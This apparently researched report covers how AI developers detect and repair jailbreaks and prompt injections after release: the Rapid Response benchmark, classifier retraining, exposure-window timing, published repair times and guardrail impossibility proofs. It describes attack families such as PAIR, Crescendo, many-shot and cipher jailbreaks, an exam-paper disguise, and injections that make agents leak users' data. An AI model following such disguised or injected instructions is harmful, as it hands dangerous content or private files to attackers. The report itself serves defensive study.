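| Ban accounts | Minutes | The people already caught | Wrongly bans some users |
| Route requests to a weaker model | As fast as the classifier that picks them out | Access to the stronger model's extra abilities | Worse answers for honest users whose requests it catches |
| Withdraw a feature or the model | Minutes | Every attack that depends on it | Every honest user loses it |

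Anthropic aims to retrain its classifiers within days to weeks, and Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of released models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The other times in the table are the author's rough estimates.

Blocking a phrase helps for a few days at most, while many people are pasting the same prompt from a forum. After that, attackers reword it.

Telling a model to behave safely does little by itself. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "Generate safe responses" in front of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Llama 3, an open-weight model, improved only marginally. A learned prefix worked much better. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it, so the researchers trained 50 such lists directly, instead of writing words, and put them in front of every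 request. For the smallest Llama 2 model, this adds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's seven billion parameters.

Arif and colleagues trained the prefix in two stages, first to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make it prefer those answers to its own earlier ones. Imitation alone made the model only slightly safer, and preference training alone made the text worse. With both, Llama 3 produced much less toxic text and wrote about as fluently as the safer model. The researchers suggest that vendors could send customers such prefixes between major releases, which typically come only once or twice a year. But customers who run the model themselves can leave the prefix out, so it protects only those who want a safer model. The toxicity and bias tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the patch would hold up against an attacker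 who adjusts his prompts to it.

Changing a setting works well when a setting is at fault, as it was when harmful text bypassed OpenAI's biology moderation in 2025.

Retraining the main model takes a lot of time and money. A classifier is a separate system, so the developer can update it far more often without changing the model. It also makes sense to add reported attacks to the training data for the next release, because a better-trained model still refuses when an attack gets past the classifiers.

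Banning an account slows down the person who was exploiting a vulnerability, but it is not strictly a patch, because the vulnerability stays open to everyone else.

Routing blocked requests to a weaker model makes each block less annoying, since honest users still get an answer, but it protects the public only as far as the weaker model is less dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would send blocked cyber requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. The company judges that Opus 5 is less able than Fable 5 to help a malicious user with biology. It will have to reassess this whenever it upgrades the fallback model, because blocked requests will then reach a more capable system.

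Withdrawing a model stops all attacks on it but also all legitimate use, as happened when the government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Blocking one subject disrupts less legitimate use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A developer can combine these measures. On the first day it can block the text that is circulating and suspend the accounts that used it for dangerous requests. It can then retrain the classifier within a week or two, drop the crude phrase filter, and save the examples for the next model.

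### The *Rapid Response* benchmark

The best-known method for retraining a classifier after an attack comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). People had publicly broken even the strongest new defences within hours of release, and the researchers feared a repeat of computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on resisting attacks had brought limited progress. They therefore asked instead how well a developer who has seen a few examples of a new jailbreak can block the whole class of attacks it belongs to.

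To measure this, they built a benchmark from six published families of attack:

- PAIR has one model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model complies.
- ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a program.
- Skeleton Key asks the model to loosen its rules and attach warnings to harmful answers.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model giving forbidden answers.
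- Crescendo starts with innocent questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden one.
- Cipher attacks put the request into code.

The researchers also made a variant of each family that the defences would not train on. In the cipher family, for example, the familiar attacks and the unseen variants used different codes. They created three sets of attacks, one for training, one to test the defences on familiar attacks and one to test them on unseen variants. Each set used 100 harmful requests that appeared in neither of the others, so a defence could not score well by memorising forbidden subjects.

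The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta. An automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed the developer could recognise a harmful answer only after the user had received it, for example because a thorough check takes too long to run while the model is writing.

All the defences relied on jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of an observed jailbreak as training data. The researchers gave this model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each family of jailbreaks and had to take steps to stop the model from refusing.

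| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any request that fits one | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Guard fine-tuning | The researchers retrain the input classifier on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
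| Embedding | Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model separates attacks from harmless requests | Lost much of its strength on unseen variants |
| Guard few-shot | The system gives the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new request | Held up better on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder that the system adds to the end of a suspicious request | Sometimes did better on unseen variants than on familiar attacks |

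With only one example from each attack family, retraining the input classifier cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. The regex method also cut it more than 15-fold on familiar attacks.

### Why retraining the classifier worked best

Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the one observed example per family, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. With 1,000 generated attempts per family, about 1.3% did. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. More variants also roughly halved attack success rates against the regex and embedding defences. Without variants, the defence prompt had beaten both the regex method and the retrained classifier, but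 it barely improved with more of them.

These results suggest why the retrained classifier performed best. A text pattern matches the wording of an attack, so a reworded attack can get past it. The few-shot method can use only five examples at a time. Retraining adjusts the classifier itself using thousands of examples, and that classifier, Llama Guard, had already been trained to recognize harmful requests.

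The quality of the generating model mattered less than the number of variants. Moving from the weakest generator, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, cut the attack success rate against the retrained classifier by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the models in between. The other defences gained very little from a stronger generator. A developer with little time should probably generate more variants before looking for a better generator.

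Some of the variants were harmless. When asked for a prompt about a bomb, the generating model wrote one requesting a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. If a developer labels such a request as an attack, the classifier learns to block something harmless. Checking the variants before training takes time, but a program can do most of it by testing whether each one draws a harmful answer.

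Some attacks still succeed after a cut of more than 15-fold. A 240-fold cut would leave at most 0.42% of familiar attacks working, even if all of them had succeeded before the repair. Since the average is 1.3%, at least 2.2% of the unseen variants must have succeeded, assuming the two test sets count equally. Someone who tried 50 independent variants at that rate would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

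The benchmark's variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to beat the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues expect that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design attacks around it. Even in the benchmark, the researchers had to add text aimed at the classifier to make many-shot jailbreaking work, because Llama Guard easily caught the ordinary version. The modified attack still failed against GPT-4o.

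### The cost in harmless requests

All five defences blocked more harmless requests than before. According to Peng and colleagues, the rise was minimal for the retrained classifier, partly because they set its blocking threshold to keep the overall refusal rate the same. That makes its improvement in catching attacks more impressive, since a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind.

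But the test of harmless requests was easy in two ways. The researchers took them from WildChat, a public collection of requests to ChatGPT that they had also used for the harmless examples in training. They acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from the collection. Such filters would tend to remove the requests that a patched classifier is most likely to block by mistake, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose or a novelist's question about a murder. The benchmark therefore probably understates how often the classifier would block people whose legitimate work comes close to forbidden subjects.

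### From the benchmark to live systems

In May 2025 Anthropic said it would use jailbreak proliferation to reinforce the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. Its policy allowed it to release a model at that level of protection only if it could fix jailbreaks rapidly, and it cited the research on this method as an important reason to believe it could. This relied heavily on a benchmark of 2024 models and known attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the method works less well on attacks unlike those in the training data, and said its bug bounty would provide a further test.

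Anthropic has published few results from live use. It reported that the classifier it trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 blocked the specific technique over 99% of the time, which is close to what Peng and colleagues found for familiar attacks. It did not report a block rate for variations on the technique, which the benchmark suggests would be lower, or say whether it had used proliferation.

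Piet and colleagues tested weekly retraining, which uses real traffic instead of generated variants. Human labels did no better than the detector's own. But the detector's labels are unreliable for a new kind of attack, whereas rapid response can begin with one confirmed example. A developer could use weekly retraining to keep up with gradual change, and rapid response whenever a bounty hunter, tester or monitor finds something new.

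Peng and colleagues tested only classifiers that check the request. These add little delay, but they may need a new patch for each new way of disguising a harmful request. Sharma and colleagues report that their output classifier, which checks the model's answer, mitigates many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking. A harmful answer looks much the same however the attacker disguised the request, so a developer with a good output classifier may not need to repair anything unless the attack also disguises the answer.

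### One jailbreak, from discovery to release

Suppose a developer's monitors find a conversation in which a user got a forbidden answer by presenting the question as an exam paper that needed marking.

The developer's staff first run the prompt many times. They then separate the disguise from the forbidden question and check whether the disguise works with other questions. Piet and colleagues had a language model separate the two, and the model was right 95% of the time. The staff find that the exam disguise succeeds in 40% of attempts on a range of forbidden subjects, so it is worth patching the whole class of prompts that use it.

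Next, a model generates 1,200 variants with different exams and different forbidden questions. A program discards 200 that ask for nothing harmful or no longer follow the technique. The staff use 800 for training and keep 200 for testing, with different forbidden questions in each group. They also ask a red-teamer to write 200 prompts that use the same idea with a different disguise, such as a television quiz, and keep these out of the training data too.

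A stricter test would leave an entire type of attack out of the training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained detectors on every type of jailbreak except one, then tested them on the missing type, repeating this for each of the five types with enough examples. A patch for the exam disguise probably won't stop a cipher, but this test can show whether the classifier has any general resistance to new attacks.

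The staff then retrain the classifier on the 800 variants and 800 harmless requests, and test it on the attacks they held back. They also replay 100,000 ordinary requests through it, along with 500 real requests from teachers who want help with marking.

| Test | Before | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam variants that succeed, of 200 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| Quiz variants that succeed, of 200 | 60 | 8 | 10 |
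| Ordinary harmless requests blocked, of 100,000 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Teachers' requests blocked, of 500 | 1 | 60 | 10 |

The first patch looks excellent on the attacks and acceptable on ordinary traffic, where the block rate rises from 0.05% to 0.07%. But it blocks 12% of the teachers' requests, because the classifier has mostly learned to flag exam papers. Teachers send so little of the traffic that these blocks barely change the overall rate. Even the small overall rise would mean 2,000 more blocked requests a day for a service that receives 10 million.

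The staff therefore add several hundred harmless marking requests to the training data and retrain. The second patch blocks 2% of the teachers' requests. Slightly more attacks succeed, though differences of one or two in 200 are too small to mean much. Which patch to release first depends on what the jailbreak gives access to. If it helps with weapons, the developer might release the first patch at once, send blocked requests to a weaker model, and switch to the second patch a few days later. If it mostly produces rude jokes, the developer can wait for the second patch.

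After the release, a quiz variant still succeeds about 5% of the time, so an attacker who tries 14 of them has an even chance of succeeding at least once. The staff need to watch the traffic for accounts making such attempts. They should also save the exam and quiz prompts permanently and rerun them whenever any part of the system changes.

### Small costs that add up

Each patch can block a few more harmless requests, and a developer may release dozens. If every patch raised the share of harmless requests blocked by 0.02 percentage points, as the first one did in the example, 50 patches would block an extra one in a hundred, a rate nobody would have chosen at the start. Developers therefore need to measure the combined effect of their patches and also fix safeguards that block harmless requests.

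In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's first biology classifier, which was so broad that people who asked about their lab results or symptoms often got an answer from a weaker model. Over several weeks the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with dangerous applications. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company did not say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost.

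The detailed rules could also help with checking patches. Anthropic's published list of harmless uses for cybersecurity, for example, includes reading system logs and taking a course. A developer could keep a few hundred real requests for each use on a list like this and test every patch against all of them. This would have revealed the problem with the teachers in the example. It would also give security professionals, who suffer most from clumsy cyber patches, more useful information than an average over all traffic.

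### Old holes that reopen

A software patch can stop working when somebody later rewrites the same part of the program. In an AI system, a fix can stop working without anyone changing it, because the classifier, the model and their settings all affect whether an attack works.

A disguise that failed on the old main model may work on its replacement. Narrowing an over-broad classifier, as Anthropic did for biology, could let an old attack through along with the harmless requests. Retraining can also weaken what a classifier learned earlier, particularly if the developer trains on only some of the accumulated examples to save money. To prevent this, Piet and colleagues tried keeping a fixed share of past samples. A developer doing this should probably keep examples of every known type of attack, even types nobody has used for months, since old prompts remain online and anyone can try them again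 for free.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on it. This is the right kind of check, but a model that has learned to refuse those exact prompts can pass and still be vulnerable to reworded versions. It would be better to generate new variants of each old technique for every check, using the same tools that produce training data for patches.

*Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can corrupt the training data that rapid response generates automatically. This is a strong reason to have people review samples of the data before it is used to train a classifier.

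### When to change an agent's permissions

For a prompt injection, a developer can also repair the system by limiting what the model can do. The harm usually comes from an action an agent takes for the attacker, such as sending an email, sharing a file or buying something, and the developer can block that action even if the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In a biology jailbreak the answer itself is harmful, so the developer has to stop the answer.

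Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page gets 50 agents to forward their users' private files to an attacker. If the developer retrains a classifier and cuts the success rate 15-fold, as Peng and colleagues did on unseen jailbreaks, about three users' files are still forwarded. If the developer instead blocks agents from sending files to addresses the user has never written to, the attacker gets no files by that route, even after rewording the instruction.

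Permissions have protected software for decades because programs can enforce them exactly. The rule about addresses belongs in ordinary code outside the model, where a hidden instruction can't override it. This is the reasoning behind the NCSC's advice to limit what a model can do. Similarly, OpenAI stopped CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent by fixing the conventional flaws, even though some prompt injections would still work.

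Narrower permissions also have drawbacks. An agent that can't email strangers can't send a job application, and users who must approve every step soon start clicking "yes" without reading. Developers can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to new contacts, but they will misjudge some actions. An attacker may also find a harmful action that the rules still allow, such as having the agent send a misleading message to the user's boss.

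Some injections need no permissions. In the NCSC's example of a job applicant who hides instructions in his CV, the model does harm just by recommending him. The employer can leave the final decision to a person, but that person may trust the recommendation. Classifiers are still useful against such injections, and they also reduce how often agents ask users to approve something an attacker wanted.

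## How quickly fixes arrive

A developer can be quick at one stage of a repair and slow at another. For example, it may block a jailbreak within a day of confirming it, but only after attackers have used it unnoticed for a month. The most important measure for the public is the exposure window, the time between when someone could first exploit a vulnerability and when a patch takes effect. If a model ships with the vulnerability, the window starts on release day, even if nobody has found it yet.

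Once someone starts exploiting the vulnerability, the rest of the window divides into five stages, and different people can time each one.

| Stage | Runs from | To | Who can time it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone first exploits the vulnerability | The developer, or a person willing to tell it, finds out | The developer, if it kept the conversations |
| Reporting | A finder has the technique | The developer receives it | The finder |
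| Confirmation | The report arrives | Staff reproduce the attack and rate it | The developer, while the finder sees only its replies |
| First mitigation | Staff confirm the attack | A filter or other measure stops most uses of it | The developer, and anyone who has the prompt and notices that it has stopped working |
| Full repair | The first mitigation takes effect | Variants of the attack fail too | The developer, though outsiders can try variants |

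Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March and a criminal finds a jailbreak on 11 March. A researcher finds the same one on 21 March and reports it on 24 March. Staff reproduce it on 26 March, block the exact wording on 27 March and release a retrained classifier on 6 April. The company could truthfully say that it responded within a day of confirming the problem, or that it finished the repair 11 days after confirming it. The researcher would count 13 days from her report to the repair. The criminal could have used the jailbreak for 26 days, if he reworded his prompt to get past the filter. The exposure window, from release to repair, lasted 36 days.

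Outsiders can measure part of the time it takes to fix a publicly posted jailbreak by running the prompt every day until it stops working. If the prompt works only one time in ten, they need 29 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that something has changed. They also risk losing their accounts, and testing a prompt about weapons would mean requesting dangerous material every day.

A period of vulnerability can also begin without a jailbreak. If Anthropic's output classifiers go down and the model keeps answering harmful requests, Anthropic treats the outage as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is public.

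### Published times and promises

The shortest published repair time is from OpenAI. CAISI's testers reported their attack on ChatGPT Agent immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Most other public figures are targets or promises.

| Company and year | Figure | Stage it belongs to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One business day for the flaws CAISI found | Report to repair | Achieved in one case |
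| OpenAI, 2025 | Three business days to acknowledge a security report | The start of confirmation | Aim, and jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Days to weeks to strengthen classifiers against a jailbreak | Discovery to mitigation | Aim |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Often 1 to 10 days to adjust classifiers | First mitigation | Company's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weeks to months to build a new kind of defence | Full repair | Company's estimate |
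| Anthropic, 2026 | Mitigation of the gravest jailbreaks starts as soon as staff confirm their severity | First mitigation | Promise |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A team watches the main report channels day and night | Reporting and confirmation | Promise |

OpenAI's one business day is close to a best case. The testers were government experts who had worked with OpenAI before, they had a working attack to demonstrate, and engineers could correct the conventional code it depended on. In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. OpenAI fixed that flaw, called ShadowLeak, in early August, six or seven weeks later. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Aim Labs reported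 it in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May. These two cases don't establish a typical time, partly because finders are more likely to publicise striking ones, but they do show that some prompt injections take much longer than a day to fix.

OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, so someone who reports one on a Friday may not hear back until Wednesday. After that, it promises updates when it has something noteworthy to share. It sets no date for the fix, but asks the finder to keep the details private in the meantime.

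Anthropic's promise about the most serious jailbreaks takes effect only after its staff confirm the severity. Confirmation was the slow stage in the Fable 5 dispute, taking about two weeks. A developer could take that long to confirm a jailbreak, then start mitigating it within an hour, and still keep the promise. Anthropic's only example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, so the harm has begun before the promise applies. The team watching the report channels should shorten the wait, but Anthropic does not say how long confirmation may take.

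### Why a three-hour classifier can take ten days

Training a new classifier is a small part of the delay. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it could create one in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours. Deploying it could take days more.

The company tested this process on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming round, split in half by date. It generated variants of the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on them and ran it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date tests speed better than a random split would, because a real patch also has to stop attacks that people try after its release. However, the newer attacks came from the same programme and probably from many of the same people.

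The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless requests. On a set of difficult but ordinary biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. That takes time, and the jailbreak keeps working until then unless the developer first releases the version that blocks more harmless requests.

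Anthropic expects fixes to take weeks to months for attacks that need more than a retrained classifier. Its draft severity scale sets no repair deadline at any level. Staff know to hurry when a vulnerability is rated "critical", but neither they nor the public can tell from the rating when a repair is late.

### Jailbreaks on launch day

Attackers often break a new model in less than a day. Dataconomy (2025) reported in August that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had broken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days of launch for about a year and a half. His method for the newest models was basically the one he had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released 11 months apart. OpenAI evidently had not stopped this method, though it may have blocked each of his prompts quickly.

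When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. OpenAI had red-teamed the model for about 5,000 hours. The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable both got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, one after three messages and the other after four. Anyone can find out how to make a Molotov cocktail without a chatbot, so these jailbreaks would score little or nothing for capability gain on the severity scales. They are good evidence that OpenAI's trained refusals were easy to get around, but readers can infer little from them about its protections against biological weapons.

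Similar claims followed in 2026. AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Seoul company bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new model half an hour after its release in February and obtained instructions for biological and chemical weapons. The company benefits from the attention, and its press release cites no independent check of the instructions.

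Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release in June. 0DIN claimed that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked within hours of the release. It called that number a minimum, because its testing ended when Anthropic suspended access.

Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim from the same period. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that Fable 5 had not produced some of his examples and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. That review could find only what Anthropic's monitors recognise, but the company's main argument is sound, because someone who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the classifiers. Launch-day claims rarely make clear whether an attack defeated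 the model's refusals or the classifiers.

0DIN's count suggests that developers could easily shorten the exposure window by testing models against catalogued jailbreaks before release, when no users are at risk. This won't remove every vulnerability, but developers have little excuse for leaving old ones open when a model launches.

Expert testers give a better idea of how fast a serious attacker might be. In April 2026 AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration. The public therefore doesn't know whether the fix worked or how long it took.

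The time needed to find a jailbreak varies a lot with the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Anthropic estimates that the four people who passed all eight levels of its public demonstration in February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even 50 hours is little more than a working week, and Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier takes up to 10 days. A skilled team that needs only six hours could have its next jailbreak ready before the repair for the last one arrives. Faster repairs could not stop such a team unless developers also made each new jailbreak much harder to find.

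### How harm grows with each day

A simple model shows what a developer gains by cutting the delay. Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak, *a* new people start using it each day, and they all keep using it until a patch arrives after *T* days. After *t* days there are *at* users. Adding these up over the whole period gives

total use = *aT*²/2 user-days

where a user-day is one person using the technique for one day. The total grows with the square of the delay because each extra day brings in new people and also gives everyone who joined earlier another day. With 20 new users a day, a one-day window gives 10 user-days and a 14-day window gives 1,960. The delay is 14 times as long and the use 196 times as great.

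The table also shows how many people ever use the technique and how many have it for at least ten days, because total use isn't always the right measure of harm.

| Days until the patch | People who use it | User-days | People with at least 10 days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| 7 | 140 | 490 | 0 |
| 14 | 280 | 1,960 | 80 |
| 30 | 600 | 9,000 | 400 |

User-days are a good measure of harms such as fraud or harassment, where each day of access produces more victims. For these harms, slow developers have the most to gain from working faster. Cutting the delay from 14 days to 13 saves 270 user-days, compared with 30 for cutting it from two days to one.

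If one use is enough to cause the harm, the number of people who have used the jailbreak matters more. That number grows in proportion to the delay, from 20 after one day to 280 after 14. If one user in 1,000 intends something serious and needs only a single answer, the chance that at least one such person has used the jailbreak is 2% after a day and 24% after 14 days. A fast patch still helps a great deal, but it doesn't undo answers already given.

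The last column fits a harm that requires sustained help from the model, as Anthropic assumed biological weapons would when it released Claude Opus 4. If an attacker needs at least ten days of help, a developer that always patches within seven days stops everyone who relies on a single jailbreak. But an attacker could continue later with another jailbreak, or might not need the model for that long. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might quickly get a detailed plan and then carry it out over months without the model. It considered this less likely but said it could not be confident.

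OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, where it expects real help to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. But an AI agent can complete hundreds of steps of a hacking task in an afternoon, so an attacker with a universal jailbreak, one that works throughout the task, could finish before even a very fast developer had confirmed the report. The need for many exchanges therefore protects the public mainly against attackers who must find a new jailbreak for each one.

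The squared growth also depends on new users continuing to join. If 200 people try a jailbreak on the first day and nobody joins later, a 14-day window gives 2,800 user-days and a one-day window gives 200, so use grows only in proportion to the delay. The same is true of a single attacker who keeps a jailbreak private. If few people adopt a jailbreak, total use stays small even when the fix is slow. At one new user every ten days, a 14-day window gives about 10 user-days, the same as a one-day window at the original rate.

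A crude first mitigation can prevent most of the use that a full repair would. Suppose the developer blocks the exact wording after one day, which stops nine users in ten, and finishes the repair after 14 days. Total use falls by about 90%, from 1,960 user-days to about 205. But the one user in ten who rewords the prompt and continues is probably more skilled and determined than the others, so the danger may fall by much less.

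*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that attackers refused by one system can move to another. If a less protected model can do the same work, a quick fix by Anthropic reduces harmful use of Claude more than it reduces total harm. Switching matters less when only the better-protected model has the dangerous ability.

### Legal deadlines cover notice

Recent rules for developers of the most advanced models do set deadlines, but for telling the authorities about serious incidents.

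| Rule | Deadline for notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services or, for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police |
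| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |

The deadlines are counted from when the company learns of the incident, or in the EU from when it learns of its model's part in one. A company that takes three months to notice an attack has therefore not missed the deadline. A jailbreak alone is not usually an incident. The California law mainly covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, catastrophic harm that has already happened, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Amazon's report on Fable 5, which involved no known victims, would probably not have triggered any of these deadlines.

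None of the three rules sets a deadline for fixing the vulnerability. A company could notify the AI Office within two days and take three months to fix it without missing a reporting deadline. The EU's rules put some pressure on the company to act, because it has to describe what it has done or plans to do and send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

Lawmakers have a fair reason not to require fixes within a set number of days. Some attacks need new defences that take months to build, and a company facing a seven-day limit could meet it with a classifier that also blocks many legitimate biology questions. A deadline for the first mitigation would be easier to justify, since a developer can nearly always restrict something while it works on a full fix.

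Companies' own safety policies don't fill the gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' policies under nine headings, from capability thresholds to accountability, none of which is repair speed. The version of Anthropic's policy then in force did require the company to fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep them from meaningfully helping someone cause a catastrophe. This rightly ties the deadline to the harm, but nobody outside the company can check whether the company met it.

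### Repair figures that are missing

The documents behind the published promises don't give the median or longest time from report to repair, or the number of vulnerabilities that reopened. Some bounty platforms show how quickly a programme usually replies, but reply speed is a poor guide to when the fix arrives, and the main jailbreak bounties are private.

The median time to fix a vulnerability could be misleading on its own. If a developer blocks nine trivial jailbreaks in a day each and leaves a serious one open for 60 days, its median is one day. Developers would need to report separate figures for each severity level. They would also need to include vulnerabilities that are still open, because a company that counts only completed fixes can look faster by leaving the difficult ones unfixed.

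To show whether repairs last, developers could rerun each repaired jailbreak, with fresh variants, after three and six months and publish the share that worked again. They could also publish the number of days each year on which a highly effective universal jailbreak was public, which outsiders could compare with Anthropic's expectation of at most one day in every five to ten. Neither figure would require them to reveal a prompt.

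## Whether repair after release is enough

Developers defend the release of models with imperfect safeguards by pointing to the repairs they will make afterwards. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can make the safeguards perfect before release.
2. The developer will find the serious vulnerabilities, or somebody will report them.
3. A repair will stop the whole class of attack as well as the reported example.
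4. The repair will arrive before anyone does serious harm.
5. The repair will reach every copy of the model in use.

Someone could accept that perfect safeguards are impossible and conclude that a dangerous model should stay unreleased. The case for releasing therefore rests on the other four premises, and how well they hold depends on the harm and on how the developer distributes the model.

### Why no safeguard is perfect

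In June 2026 NIST announced Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many hostile prompts, since anyone can make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather to the start of an old one.

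For any large number *n*, only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many hostile prompts that no program that short can print. Suppose the guardrails, which Vassilev treats as a program that checks proofs, could verify this about even one such prompt. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs only some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. It would be far shorter than *n* bits but would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify that a prompt is one of these.

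Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any guardrails, but the 2025 text does not justify this last step. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to print the prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. A finite filter could stop every hostile prompt by blocking all prompts.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use well-known theorems in computer science to prove a more careful result. If a model can produce any string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can check for a list of banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether running it would ever erase the user's files. A filter that blocks every file-erasing program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless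 ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run.

These theorems do not give an error rate, and a filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings that nobody will ever type. Amer and colleagues also note that perfect enforcement is possible when outputs have a limited length, as they do in real systems. In principle the filter could be a lookup table, though it would be too large for anyone to write. The best evidence for the premise is that AISI's testers have broken every system they attacked.

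Vassilev's advice does not depend on his proof. He recommends that developers keep red teams searching for new hostile prompts, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. He points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and that a prompt that beats the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. Nobody has shown that any current model meets this goal, and expert testers have found exploits in as little as a few hours.

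### Whether the developer hears of the serious holes

Bounties, forum monitoring and dedicated testers have all turned up serious jailbreaks, but they miss one that a capable attacker keeps secret unless someone else finds it too. Peng and colleagues write that monitoring works especially well if most people who find vulnerabilities mean well and use techniques similar to those of attackers. They also suggest that attackers may try a jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous, which would give monitors an early chance to notice it.

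Attackers can avoid some of this exposure by practising on other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private. The closed model's developer would then see only the finished attack. This method is probably unreliable against the best-defended models, because CAISI found that attacks that work on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. Even so, it makes skilled, patient attackers harder to notice than one would expect from the bounty figures.

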